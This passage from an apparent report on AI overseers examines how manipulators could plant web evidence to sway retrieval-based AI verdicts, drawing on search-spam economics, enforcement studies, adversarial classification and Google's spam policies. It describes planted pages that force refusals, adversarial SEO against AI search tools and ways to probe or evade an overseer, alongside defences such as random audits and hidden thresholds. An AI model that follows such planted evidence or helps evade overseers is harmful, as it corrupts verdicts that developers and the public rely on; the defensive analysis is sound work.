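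Manipulators can also exploit a fixed rule. If all sources must agree, one planted page that disagrees can block any verdict, which helps a seller whose false claim would otherwise be marked "refuted". In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' tests, attacks designed to cause a refusal succeeded 59 to 87% of the time on the standard version of Natural Questions. Two defences that have the model reason about unreliable or conflicting passages cut this to between 0 and 8%, while RobustRAG left it at 11 to 53%.

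A manipulator's gain from an abstention depends on how the operator handles it. The training reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used counts inconclusive evidence as a pass. If abstentions go to human moderators, as in CaseLaw, a manipulator may gain only a delay, though enough disputed claims could overwhelm the moderators. Recording why the overseer abstained also helps. A lack of evidence is normal for a new heat pump, but if evidence suddenly conflicts on a claim that several independent sources had already settled, there is good reason to check who published the newest pages.

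## What search manipulation costs, earns and loses to enforcement

Most search spammers run a business, so a defence can succeed by making planted pages unprofitable, even if it doesn't remove them all. Researchers have bought goods from spammers' shops, estimated how many orders the shops took and timed how quickly the owners replaced what they lost to enforcement. Their figures show fairly clearly which kinds of enforcement hurt spammers.

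### When manipulation pays

Manipulation is worth attempting if

$$pV > C$$

Here p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth, and C is the cost, including replacing whatever defenders remove. Demoting a page lowers p. Cutting off a seller's payments lowers V, and seizing its web address raises C.

In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) found a fake Chanel shop that had left its visitor statistics open to the public. The shop had 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, and they estimated that it received about one order for every 151 visits. A counterfeit handbag might sell for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. If every order was for such a bag, each visit was worth $230 ÷ 151, or about $1.52, before shipping and payment fees. The shop made money as long as attracting a visitor cost less than that. The real figure was probably lower, because the shop issued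 order numbers before customers paid, and some customers must have backed out.

### Fifty-two campaigns selling counterfeit goods

The Chanel shop was part of a much larger trade. From November 2013 to July 2014, Wang and colleagues searched Google every day for 16 luxury brands and product types, using 100 search terms for each and checking the top 100 results for cloaking. They found 2.77 million poisoned results, which led to counterfeit shops. These results pointed to 27,008 doorways, which are sites that rank in search and pass visitors on to another site. The doorways led to 7,484 shops. For the five most heavily targeted brands, poisoned results made up 31 to 42% of the top 100 at their peak.

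To find out who was responsible, the researchers tried to group the sites into campaigns, which are sets of pages, sites and accounts that one operator runs for one purpose. They labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a classifier on the pages' HTML, since campaigns tend to reuse their own templates. Network addresses were less useful because unrelated campaigns used the same hosting services. In tests on labelled pages, the classifier picked the right campaign out of 52 for 86.8% of the pages.

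Those 52 campaigns accounted for 58% of the poisoned results and about 11,000 of the doorways, but only 828 of the shops. The researchers couldn't trace the rest. A few big operators therefore seem to have dominated the search results, with smaller shares going to many minor or unidentified ones.

Campaigns with more sites weren't reliably more successful. One campaign with 95 doorways poisoned searches for Beats by Dre headphones for months, alongside rivals with 439 and 926 doorways. Many campaigns also sold several brands. The operator of the Chanel shop had 92 shops covering 30 brands, so trouble with one brand owner would have cost it only part of its income.

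Customs seizures were a minor expense. The researchers collected about 279,000 shipping records, covering nine months, from a supplier that let anyone look them up. About 256,000 orders had reached the customer, and authorities had seized about 19,000, or 7%. If a bag costs $20 to make, replacing the seized ones adds less than $2 to the production cost of each successful delivery.

### What demotion, warnings and seizures achieved

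Wang and colleagues measured the effect of enforcement by placing 1,408 test orders at 290 shops, stopping before payment each time. The shops numbered their orders consecutively, so the difference between two test orders' numbers gave an upper limit on how many real orders had come in between.

Demotion seems to work when it is thorough. In mid-December 2013, the poisoned results of a campaign called KEY fell sharply. Orders at its shops fell soon afterwards, and then the shops stopped processing orders. Google appears to have pushed most of KEY's results out of the top 100 and labelled half of the rest as hacked. But the operator may also have stopped promoting the doorways, and the researchers could not establish the cause.

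Moving a campaign's results off the first page may do little to reduce its sales. During most of March 2014, the campaign with 95 doorways had almost no results in the top 10 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. However, it may have ranked better for searches that the researchers weren't tracking, which could explain the orders.

Warning labels and seizures both came late and reached few sites:

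| Measure | Coverage | Average time before action | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's "This site may be hacked" label | 2.5% of poisoned results | 13–32 days | Visitors could still click through |
| Seizures through the law firm Greer, Burns & Crain | 214 of 7,484 shops | 58–68 days | Operators replaced 130, within 7 days on average |
| Seizures through SMGPA, a brand-protection service | 76 of 7,484 shops | 48–56 days | Operators replaced 57, within 15 days on average |

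Google labelled only a site's home page, while the poisoned results often pointed to pages deeper in the site. Labelling every poisoned result from the same sites would have increased the number of labels by 49%.

Two firms working for brand owners seized almost 40,000 domains in a little over two years. But the seizures took only 3.9% of the shops in the study, and operators were prepared for them. One fake Chanel shop had already moved to a second domain when its first was seized on July 11, 2014.

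The problem is easier to see with a measure from Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, a study of email spam. They count the damage from an intervention as the cost of the replacement plus the revenue lost while the operator arranges it. If R is the replacement cost, v the revenue per day and d the number of days lost, the damage is

$$R + vd$$

When a brand owner seized the domain of a fake Abercrombie shop, the operator pointed its doorway pages at a new domain within 24 hours. The new domain cost a few dollars, while the legal process for seizing a domain can cost 50 to 100 times as much. Brand owners could therefore easily spend more on a seizure than the operator lost.

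### Faster clean-up and more hacked sites

Many doorways are hacked sites, so cleaning them sooner is another way to raise spammers' costs. In the online drug trade, hacked sites were cleaned sooner, but spammers made up for it by hacking more.

*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) tracked Google's results for 218 drug-related searches from April 2010 to September 2013. Hacked sites that redirected visitors, usually to unlicensed pharmacies, rose from around 30% of results in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of results over most of the study. The redirects also dominated the results for searches that weren't for illegal drugs, such as "prozac side effects".

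During the same study, the median time before a hacked site was cleaned or dropped out of the results fell from about 30 days to about 15, but the number of hacked sites per 100 search results rose from about one to nearly four. If four times as many sites each last half as long, about twice as many are redirecting at any moment. This rough calculation fits the doubling in the share of results.

Some infections lasted much longer than the median. About 17% lasted at least six months, and 459 sites redirected visitors for two years or more. University sites were among the slowest to recover until 2011, when they caught up and .org sites began to lag. Leontiadis and colleagues suggest that attackers may have switched targets.

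Redirects finally declined in 2013, around the time major browsers began hiding people's search terms from the sites they clicked on. Many redirects had used those terms to recognise likely customers. The researchers don't claim that the browser change caused the decline. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies rose as redirects fell, so some of the decline may reflect a switch from one method to the other.

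### An operator under little pressure

Spammers may not have needed to be very efficient. For *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a botnet, a network of hacked machines under one operator's control, that poisoned Google results for popular searches. Over nine months they found 1,497 hacked websites in it, far fewer machines than email spammers typically used. Yet on one day in April 2011, it supplied 69% of the poisoned results they detected. It could fill the results for a search within 24 hours, while Google took more than 48 hours to start responding.

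The operator ran this network carelessly. After one software update, a third of the sites were still running an old version that promoted outdated searches. The rest of the network kept linking to nearly all the sites that owners had cleaned, which wasted those links. The software could generate backup addresses in case defenders shut down its main server, but nobody had registered any of them, presumably because the operator had never needed one. The researchers told nearly 70 site owners about the infection, but only seven removed it.

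Action against the fake antivirus business had much more effect. In spring 2011, the botnet sent most of its visitors to sellers of this software. The FBI and others acted against the business that summer, and the botnet's active redirects almost disappeared. The operator tried malware, cut-price software and paid clicks, but never returned to the earlier level of activity.

The hacked sites were still available, so p and C had probably changed little, but V had collapsed. Wang, Savage and Voelker conclude that attacking income worked much better than cleaning up sites. They rely on events that coincided for one operator, although that operator's search for other income makes their explanation more plausible.

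### Small earnings from nearly free pages

Search spam can be profitable even when it earns very little, if it also costs very little. In *Characterizing Long-tail SEO Spam on Cloud Web Hosting Services*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2016) found 318,470 doorway pages on ten cloud services, eight of which offered free hosting. The pages targeted long, specific phrases that few other pages competed for, and 6% of them reached the top 10 for their phrase.

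One operator had 384 of these pages. They received 1,495 clicks in October 2014, which comes to $396 at an estimated $0.265 per click, or about $1 per page. By January 2015, the monthly total had reached an estimated $665.

Pages on these services lasted about seven weeks on average. At $1 a month, such a page would earn about $1.70, so the business is profitable only if each page costs less than that to produce. Spammers kept costs below that by generating pages from templates. The cloud companies removed pages but often left the operator's directory in place, and new pages appeared faster than old ones disappeared.

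### Payment processing as the narrow point

Selling goods requires a way to get paid, which is harder to replace than a web page. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam emails sent between August and October 2010. They then made more than 100 purchases of drugs, replica watches, software and similar goods from the shops that the emails advertised, which let them compare the services that the spammers depended on:

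| Service | Concentration | Cost or delay of replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain registration | One registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month, available on demand |
| Payment | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Set-up fees and at least five days' delay |

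If a shop takes $1,000 a day, losing a domain for a day costs it about $1,001, while losing its bank account for five days costs $5,000 plus fees. The payment company may also keep money it has held back as security. The shop may struggle to find another bank, because few will knowingly handle such business.

An effective enforcement target has to be a service that many spammers share and can't easily replace. A few registrars and hosts served much of the trade, but their customers could easily switch to others. According to Discover's *How to stop spammers*, the researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse payments to known spammers' banks, as already happened with some online gambling. The magazine raised civil liberties as one objection.

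In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin welcomed the finding but warned that closing these accounts wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam doesn't sell anything directly. One of the three banks, in Latvia, had already dropped the customer, according to its parent company. When Levchenko and colleagues placed further orders over the next four months, many sellers were still using the same banks, but many others had switched.

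Sellers of counterfeit luxury goods may have had a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues completed purchases at 16 shops belonging to 12 campaigns, and all the payments went through three banks, two in China and one in Korea. They did not test whether losing access to those banks would have hurt the campaigns.

### Acting on campaigns instead of pages

An operator loses almost nothing when one page is removed, so removal has to happen in bulk. The 52 luxury campaigns averaged about 31,000 poisoned results, 210 doorways and 16 shops each. A search company that recognised a campaign's template could demote all of these together, leaving the operator no spare sites. Wang and colleagues recommend enforcement at this level but didn't test it. The classifier also mislabels about one page in eight, so someone would have to check its results before taking drastic action.

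Affiliate accounts offer another way to find everything one operator owns. Many doorway pages earn commission by sending customers to a retailer, and their links contain an account number that identifies whom the retailer's affiliate programme should pay. Liao and colleagues traced 225,008 doorway pages to only 342 such numbers. Closing one account would cut off the income from an average of 658 pages, even if they were on several cloud services. Most of the programmes were reputable, such as Amazon's, and had rules against this kind of spam, so they had both the authority and the information to act.

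The drug trade relied on traffic brokers, intermediate sites that collected visitors from hacked sites and sent them to pharmacies. Leontiadis and colleagues found about 900 redirecting addresses on an average day but only 41 brokers. The largest connected group contained about 380 of those addresses and six brokers. Even so, defenders had concentrated on the hacked sites. Among sites seen for at least two days, the median broker survived for 86 days, compared with 34 for a hacked site.

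*Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011), an earlier study by the same researchers, reports that redirection chains connected 96% of the infected domains to one another. Shutting down a few brokers could therefore make hundreds of hacked sites useless, at least until the operators redirected their traffic elsewhere.

Only seven hosting networks regularly carried more than ten brokers each. When one of them, an American cloud provider, apparently shut down its brokers in 2013, some moved to a network in the Netherlands. The researchers therefore argue that hosts would have to act together, and that search companies should demote the hacked sites at the same time.

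### Cheaper pages and more rivals in 2026

Language models have reduced C further. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports data from the advertising measurement firm DoubleVerify showing that monthly ad requests on sites filled with low-quality generated text rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A request is only an opportunity to show an ad, so income may have grown more slowly.

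In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many of these sites as a year earlier, but traffic to them only quadrupled, so average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth. The trade kept growing anyway, as one would expect if a new site costs almost nothing. Advertising companies could play the part that banks played for spam shops, because these sites need someone to sell their advertising space.

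Competition can also reduce the value of manipulation without ending it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, using pages about fictional products. In one test, Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended a fictional camera 34% of the time without manipulation and 59% of the time with it. They then used manipulation on up to four competing pages at once. A page generally did better with manipulation than without it, but when all the pages used it, they did worse than when none did.

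This is a prisoner's dilemma: each party gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Suppose an AI assistant recommends the Norvik 3 heat pump to half its users and a rival pump to the other half. If only one maker manipulates the assistant, its pump is recommended to 70% of users and the other maker's to 20%. If both do, each pump is recommended to 30%, because the assistant often recommends neither. Each maker does better by manipulating, whatever the other does, but when both do it, each ends up below the 50% it started with.

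The refusals are realistic, since Claude 3 Opus, running in the search tool Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several pages tried to manipulate it. But these systems date from 2024, and the researchers told them to consider the test pages, so the experiment didn't test how hard it is to get a page into the results. It is better evidence of the incentives than of how easily anyone could exploit a current system.

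Ordinary optimisation may follow a similar pattern. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) cites a finding that the gains from rewriting pages for AI search shrink when several documents use the same strategies. Sellers may keep optimising even as the gains fall, because a seller that stops alone loses ground to the others. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models the search platform and the people optimising for it as players in a repeated game, and proposes changing the incentives by rewarding content that a language model can verify.

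### Applying the condition to an overseer

V may be far larger for an AI overseer's verdict than for a click. At $0.265 a click, a verdict worth $10,000 to a seller is worth about 38,000 clicks. The marketing company in the Fudan experiment charged $14 for 13 posts. If those posts were the only expense, buying them would be worthwhile if the chance of winning the verdict were above about 1 in 700. Removing the posts afterwards would barely change this, because the seller could buy more.

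Blocking payments, the best remedy against spam, may also be unavailable against people who manipulate the evidence an AI overseer retrieves. A seller of peptides or heat pumps still needs a bank, but someone who manipulates a verdict may benefit without receiving a payment. A developer might gain permission to release a model, or a political group might gain a "supported" label on a false claim. Manipulators may still rely on other shared services, such as the companies that sell posts or the networks that host them, but spammers replaced these kinds of service most easily.

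Manipulating an overseer is harder than manipulating a search engine in one important way, because the manipulator may not find out whether it worked. Search spammers can look up their rankings and count their orders. Suppose one planted page in 50 works and each costs $1. A manipulator who can see the overseer's verdicts spends about $50 to find a page that works and then makes more like it, while one who can't see them keeps spending about $50 per success and may never learn that there was one.

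Secrecy protects only some overseers in this way. A public fact-checker publishes its verdicts, and a developer usually learns its own model's score. A manipulator might also practise on a public AI search tool that uses the same search engine as the overseer.

Being caught also costs some manipulators much more than others. If q is the chance of exposure and L is the resulting loss, manipulation pays only if

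$$pV > C + qL$$

An anonymous spammer who is caught may lose a domain worth a few dollars, while a well-known developer could lose customers, contracts and the trust of regulators. If a verdict is worth $1 million to the developer and exposure would cost it $100 million, a 1% chance of exposure is enough to cancel the expected gain, even if the manipulation is certain to work.

However, q may be small if someone else plants the evidence. Nestaas and colleagues also tested manipulative text on a page unconnected with the site it promoted. It worked on Bing at most a quarter of the time, but in 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer didn't mention the page containing the text. An investigator who found such a page would still have to prove who paid for it.

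## How search companies kept adapting their defences

Spammers study each new defence and adapt to it, so a filter that catches most spam today may catch much less next year. Researchers have modelled this contest as a game. For more than two decades, Google has repeatedly rewritten its rules, updated its detection systems and changed its penalties.

### Filters that change the spam they receive

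Most machine-learning methods assume that a classifier doesn't affect the data it classifies. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that spam breaks this assumption because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter in use. They treated filtering as a game in which each side has costs and gains, and tested the idea on email.

They started with naive Bayes, then the standard kind of spam filter. It gives each word a score based on how much more common the word is in spam than in honest messages, adds up the scores and blocks a message if the total is too high. A spammer can bring the total down by adding innocent words. The researchers also built a filter that expects this. If A(x) is the message that a spammer would turn x into, the probability that a spammer sends the message x′ is

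$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The sum covers every original message that the spammer would disguise as x′. So a message that looks innocent can still be suspicious if the spammer would make a lot of ordinary spam look like it.

The test used 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per message:

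| Filter | What the spammer did | Spam missed | Honest messages blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Replaced words with synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The second filter recovered all of that loss in one case and most of it in the other. It also blocked fewer honest messages, because a suspicious message is more likely to be honest if it arrives undisguised when a spammer could easily have disguised it.

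These results generously assume that the adversary-aware filter was designed with knowledge of what the spammer could change and how much effort each change would take, while the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other, and the game never settled. Spammers added certain innocent words, so the next filter treated those words as signs of spam. When spammers dropped them, the filter began treating the words as innocent again, and spammers went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, both well above the ordinary filter's. A filter that also accounted for tricks from earlier rounds might have escaped the cycle, but the researchers didn't try one.

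### When ranking by relevance backfires

Web authors can also respond to a search engine by changing what they write about. The usual theory of ranking, the probability ranking principle, is to order pages by how likely they are to be relevant to the query. Under some standard assumptions, this serves searchers best when the collection of pages is fixed. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proved that it can serve them worse than another method once web authors adapt to the ranking.

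An example based on one of their theorems shows why. Two authors write about heat pumps. Of every 100 searches, 70 are about prices and 30 about performance in cold weather. Each author can cover either subject or both. A page on both is worth 0.9 to a reader, and a page only on the reader's question is worth 1. Readers open only the first result, and authors earn whatever value their readers get.

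| What the two authors cover | Value under relevance ranking | Value with some randomness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices; prices | 35 + 35 = 70 | 35 + 35 = 70 |
| Prices; both subjects | 70 + 27 = 97 | 47 + 48 = 95 |
| Both subjects; both subjects | 45 + 45 = 90 | 45 + 45 = 90 |

Relevance ranking always puts a page on one topic above a page that covers two. If one author writes about prices, the other earns 35 by doing the same, 30 by writing about cold weather and 27 by covering both. Both authors therefore write about prices, and 30 of every 100 searchers find nothing useful.

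Now suppose that when a price page and a combined page compete for a search about prices, the search engine puts the combined page first a third of the time. The combined page then earns 48, so it is worth writing. Neither author can do better by switching, and the total value rises from 70 to 95. A few people searching for prices get a slightly worse page, but those asking about cold weather now get an answer.

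Randomness doesn't always help. Ben Basat and colleagues found that no ranking method has a better worst case than relevance ranking if every page covers one subject and all authors write equally well. When authors differ in skill, relevance ranking can leave readers with only about half of the value those authors could have provided. With two authors, choosing at random between pages of similar quality guarantees at least 59% of that value. The model assumes authors know the ranking method and profit only when readers do. Spammers often profit when readers don't, so the result applies more to honest authors' choice of subject than to spam.

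Theorists have also asked whether authors ever stop adjusting their pages. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, proved that in their model authors stop under relevance ranking but may not under other methods. But in *The Search for Stability* (2023), where authors start from an existing page and are penalised for departing from it, relevance ranking can leave two authors with no stable outcome. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), the same can happen when authors compete on several queries at once. The answer depends on the details of the model, so theory gives a search company little reason to expect that authors will stop changing their pages.

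### Copying the winners

Real authors rarely know how a search engine ranks pages. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) tested what authors do without that knowledge, using a competition among 52 students on an information retrieval course. The students wrote texts of up to 150 words for 31 queries, usually five students to a query, and could revise them over eight rounds. High rankings earned them credit towards their course grade. They saw how everyone's texts had ranked in the previous round, but the researchers never told them how the ranking worked.

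The students copied the winners. Texts that lost for several rounds before winning gradually became more like earlier winners in their share of query words, share of common words and variety of vocabulary, whether they had started above or below the winners on these measures. Over the rounds, the texts generally used more query words and a less varied vocabulary, even though the researchers penalised keyword stuffing.

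Copying the winner makes sense when the ranking is secret. Suppose a page scores highest when query words make up a certain share of its text, and scores lower the further it is from that share in either direction. If a page with 2% ranks below one with 5%, the best share must be above 2%, so it is reasonable to move towards the winner. Raifer and colleagues proved that, for rankings of this kind, doing so limits how much authors could regret their choice once they knew how the ranking worked. The actual ranking was more complicated, but the students still moved towards the winner.

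The researchers then trained a program to predict which losing text would win next, using only the students' changes and each text's similarity to the last winner. It labelled 87.8% of the texts correctly, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every text would lose. The rankings had therefore revealed much of the ranking method, even though it was kept secret.

### Google's rules, raters and penalties

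Google publishes rules about which practices it treats as spam, but it doesn't publish how it detects them. It also reserves the right to act against practices the rules don't mention. Automated systems do most of the detection, and Google uses reports from the public mainly to improve those systems instead of handling each complaint separately.

Google has used SpamBrain, its main AI-based spam detection system, since 2018. Human quality raters follow published guidelines to judge samples of search results, which helps Google evaluate changes to its ranking systems. Their ratings don't directly change any page's ranking, but Google points site owners to the raters' guidelines on mass-produced and low-effort pages. Separately, Google's reviewers can impose a manual action, which demotes pages or removes them from the results. Google notifies the site's owner, who can fix the problem or appeal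 by filing a reconsideration request.

Google's major updates responded to the kinds of spam common at the time. Panda, in February 2011, demoted sites with a lot of low-quality content, including "content farms" that produced articles in bulk to attract search traffic. Google said it noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of American queries. Penguin, in April 2012, targeted keyword stuffing and manipulative links, and affected about 3.1% of English queries. In 2016, Google changed Penguin so that it mostly discounted spam links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to. This change also means that rivals have little to gain from planting spam links to get a site penalised.

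In March 2024, Google released a large ranking update alongside new policies on mass-produced content, expired domains and site reputation. Google warned that rankings would fluctuate more than usual because several systems were changing at once and would reinforce one another. It later said the changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but it didn't publish the data behind this figure.

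### Publishers' complaints and the right to reasons

Publishers in Europe complained that the site reputation policy systematically pushed them down the results and cost them advertising income, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. On August 30, 2026, Google stopped applying manual demotions under the policy to results shown in the European Economic Area to settle the case, according to Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026).

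Google may now penalise a coupon page on a newspaper's site for searchers in Boston but not for those in Berlin. In Europe, it may instead rank that section separately from the rest of the site. Google says its reviewers decide whether a section belongs to its host by considering its design, quality and stated authorship, and whether the same content appears on other sites. No single factor is decisive. In the policy's examples, a coupon section that the publisher curates and takes responsibility for is probably acceptable, while an unsigned article about CBD oil, copied from a marketplace and linked from nowhere else on the site, probably isn't.

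Google now promises a quick answer and more detailed reasons to European sites that appeal, and these sites can take the dispute to an outside body. Google also says it doesn't hold an earlier manual action under this policy against a page when it ranks that page again.

### Extending the rules to AI answers

Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist behind the hot-dog article, deliberately chose a harmless subject. His investigation also found similar tactics in AI answers about medical supplements and retirement finances, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. Google added AI answers to its written definition of spam in May 2026. A site that manipulates them can now lose its place in ordinary search results too, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

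Google said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced. If so, the rules covered Germain's article when it got through, and the problem was detection. PPC Land reported that Lily Ray, a search consultant, had asked why Google's fact-checking and consensus mechanisms weren't filtering out this kind of manipulation.

A spam update followed in June, although Southern doubted that Google could easily enforce the new rule against text planted on honest sites. Another update in August seems to have targeted mass-produced AI content (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). By early October, Google had released four spam updates in 2026, and the interval between them had shrunk to 37 days (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). A Google representative attributed the pace to the amount of new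 content and said that the company was using AI to catch more spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*).

Google also kept changing its rules. On October 1, it told site owners that it was "critical" for a person to check AI-generated content, including page titles and image descriptions, for accuracy before publishing it. Later that month, it extended its guidelines to a new category of user-generated spam. In *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (2026), Montti interpreted this change as a sign of more manual actions to come.

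### Whether the updates worked

The best-known outside test, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), predates AI answers. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, which earn a site commission, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text.

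Google's updates noticeably reduced affiliate spam, but the effects were mostly short-lived. Google replied that the study was limited to product reviews and didn't reflect the overall quality of its search. It also pointed out that the researchers had found some improvement over the year, and better results on Google than on its competitors. Both points are fair. Product reviews attract unusually heavy spam because they lead straight to a purchase, so one can't extend the findings to all searches. But an overseer checking a manufacturer's claim would be doing much the same kind of search.

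An update with a temporary effect may still be useful. If spammers recover within a few months, the quality of search results would rise and fall with regular updates, but might steadily decline without them. The study couldn't test this because nobody can observe Google's results without the updates.

Ray has since tested a situation closer to the one an overseer faces. Many companies publish "best of" lists that put their own product first, hoping AI tools will repeat the recommendation. Rijo reports that in Ray's test of 100 queries about business software, when Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left the company that published it out of their recommendations 83% of the time. Google's AI Overviews also cited these lists 38% less than before. This suggests that Google has become better at discounting self-promotion, but Ray's company sells advice to businesses that Google has penalised.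 The 83% also has no baseline, and some of those products might not have been recommended anyway. The AI answers still used the lists as sources, so other claims in the lists could have influenced them.

### The case for and against secrecy

Search companies keep their ranking signals secret so that spammers can't aim at them directly. This probably slows spammers, who have to experiment instead, and each experiment takes time and may expose a site. But Raifer and colleagues' students managed without knowing the signals, and secrecy can fail even without top-ranked pages to copy. Lowd and Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* that an outsider can learn enough about some hidden spam filters to defeat them.

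Honest publishers suffer much of the harm from these changes. When a site loses its traffic after an update, the owner may not know which pages caused the loss or whether they broke any rule. An industry of consultants has grown up to guess at the causes. Ray told her readers that she had spent most of 2026 looking for patterns across hundreds of affected sites. Wrong guesses hurt spammers less than small publishers, because spammers can lose a site and start another.

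Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a search company is treating sites fairly or improving its results. For example, nobody outside Google can reproduce its figure of 45%. Researchers can collect results and measure them independently, but Google's spam policies prohibit automated queries without its permission. The ban makes it harder for spammers to track their rankings and for anyone to repeat a study that needs thousands of queries.

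### What an overseer could publish, hide and vary

An operator can sort an overseer's rules by how hard they would be for a manipulator to satisfy dishonestly. A rule that requires two independent sources is nearly as hard to beat when everyone knows it, provided the sources are hard to corrupt. The operator can safely publish rules like this, along with which kinds of source count, when the overseer abstains, how often it is wrong on test cases and how to appeal. Honest developers then know what evidence they need. But if a manipulator knew that the overseer merges passages with an embedding similarity above 0.95, they could reword each passage until its similarity fell below that figure. The operator should keep thresholds like this hidden and change them from time to time. An independent auditor could inspect them in confidence, which would answer part of the objection to secrecy.

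Some defences work even if manipulators know exactly how they work. Suppose people re-check a random 5% of verdicts and detect planted evidence in 80% of the affected cases they see. Each manipulated verdict then has a 4% chance of exposure. A manipulator who wins one verdict will probably escape detection, but the chance of winning 50 without being caught is 0.96 to the power of 50, or about 13%. The operator could also check the most valuable verdicts more often, since a manipulator may want only one.

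The overseer could also choose at random among several search engines and several wordings of each query. If a manipulator has planted a page in the results for only one of four equally likely combinations, the overseer will see that page a quarter of the time. Ben Basat and colleagues proposed a different kind of randomness, which works by changing what authors want to write and doesn't depend on surprise. Random choices can also be unfair, because the same answer might pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. The operator should record each choice so that a reviewer can repeat the check exactly, and should run several combinations when the verdict matters a lot.

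Frequent changes alone aren't enough. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, the filter changed every round, but the spammers still returned to an old trick once the filter no longer caught it. The operator of an AI overseer should keep testing each new version against every earlier kind of manipulation, including those that seem to have disappeared.

### What a developer is owed after a wrong verdict

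A wrong verdict could delay a model's release or damage a developer's reputation, so the developer should be able to challenge it. Google's European procedure is a reasonable starting point. It provides notice, reasons, a prompt answer and an outside body to settle disputes. An overseer's operator can also show the developer the claim it checked, the passages the judge read and the rule it applied. If it rejected a page as planted, it could tell the developer so without revealing how it detects such pages, and leave the outside reviewer to examine the detection method.

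An operator who corrects a verdict may also need to undo its other effects by removing it from a library of precedents, restoring a benchmark score or discarding the training rewards that depended on it. If a model has already trained on those rewards, the operator might have to repeat part of the training.

Appeals introduce a bias, because developers have no reason to appeal errors in their favour. Suppose an overseer makes 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts, half of them for developers and half against. If appeals correct 40 of the 50 errors against developers and none of the others, 60 errors remain, 50 of which favour developers. An operator who judged the overseer by the outcome of appeals would also see only the errors that make it look too strict, and might make it more lenient. Other people therefore need a way to challenge favourable verdicts, and the random checks should cover passes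 as well as failures.

Reviewers can also make new mistakes. In the DeepFact experiment, the agent's arguments led experts to abandon correct answers. Appeals should therefore be decided on evidence that the reviewer can check independently, and a developer who submits new pages shouldn't choose all of it.

### A substitute for clicks and complaints

Search companies get constant feedback from users, who click on some results and ignore others, return quickly from pages that disappoint them, and report spam. These signals are imperfect, since a persuasive false page may get plenty of clicks, and spammers can fake clicks and complaints. But the signals arrive in huge numbers and cover nearly every subject, so a sudden change can alert the company to a problem.

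An overseer gets much less feedback than a search company. Nobody clicks on its evidence, and if the verdict feeds straight into training, nobody may read it. The complaints it does get come mostly from developers who failed. Its operator therefore has to create feedback, for example by mixing in test cases with known answers. Cases with only honest evidence would measure ordinary errors, and cases with planted evidence would measure how often the planted evidence changes the verdict. The operator can run these tests without putting false pages on the web, because software can add the planted text to the search results before the overseer reads them, as in the Cornell Tech experiment.

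The number of test cases limits what they can establish. If an overseer passes 300 cases in a row, the operator can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on such cases is below 1%, because an overseer that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. That figure applies only to the kinds of claims and manipulation in the test. An overseer might do well on claims about famous people and badly on claims about new heat pumps, so each type of claim needs its own test cases.

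To test the retriever, the operator can add planted documents to a private copy of the corpus and see whether they reach the top results. Adding planted text directly to the results bypasses the retriever, so it doesn't test it.

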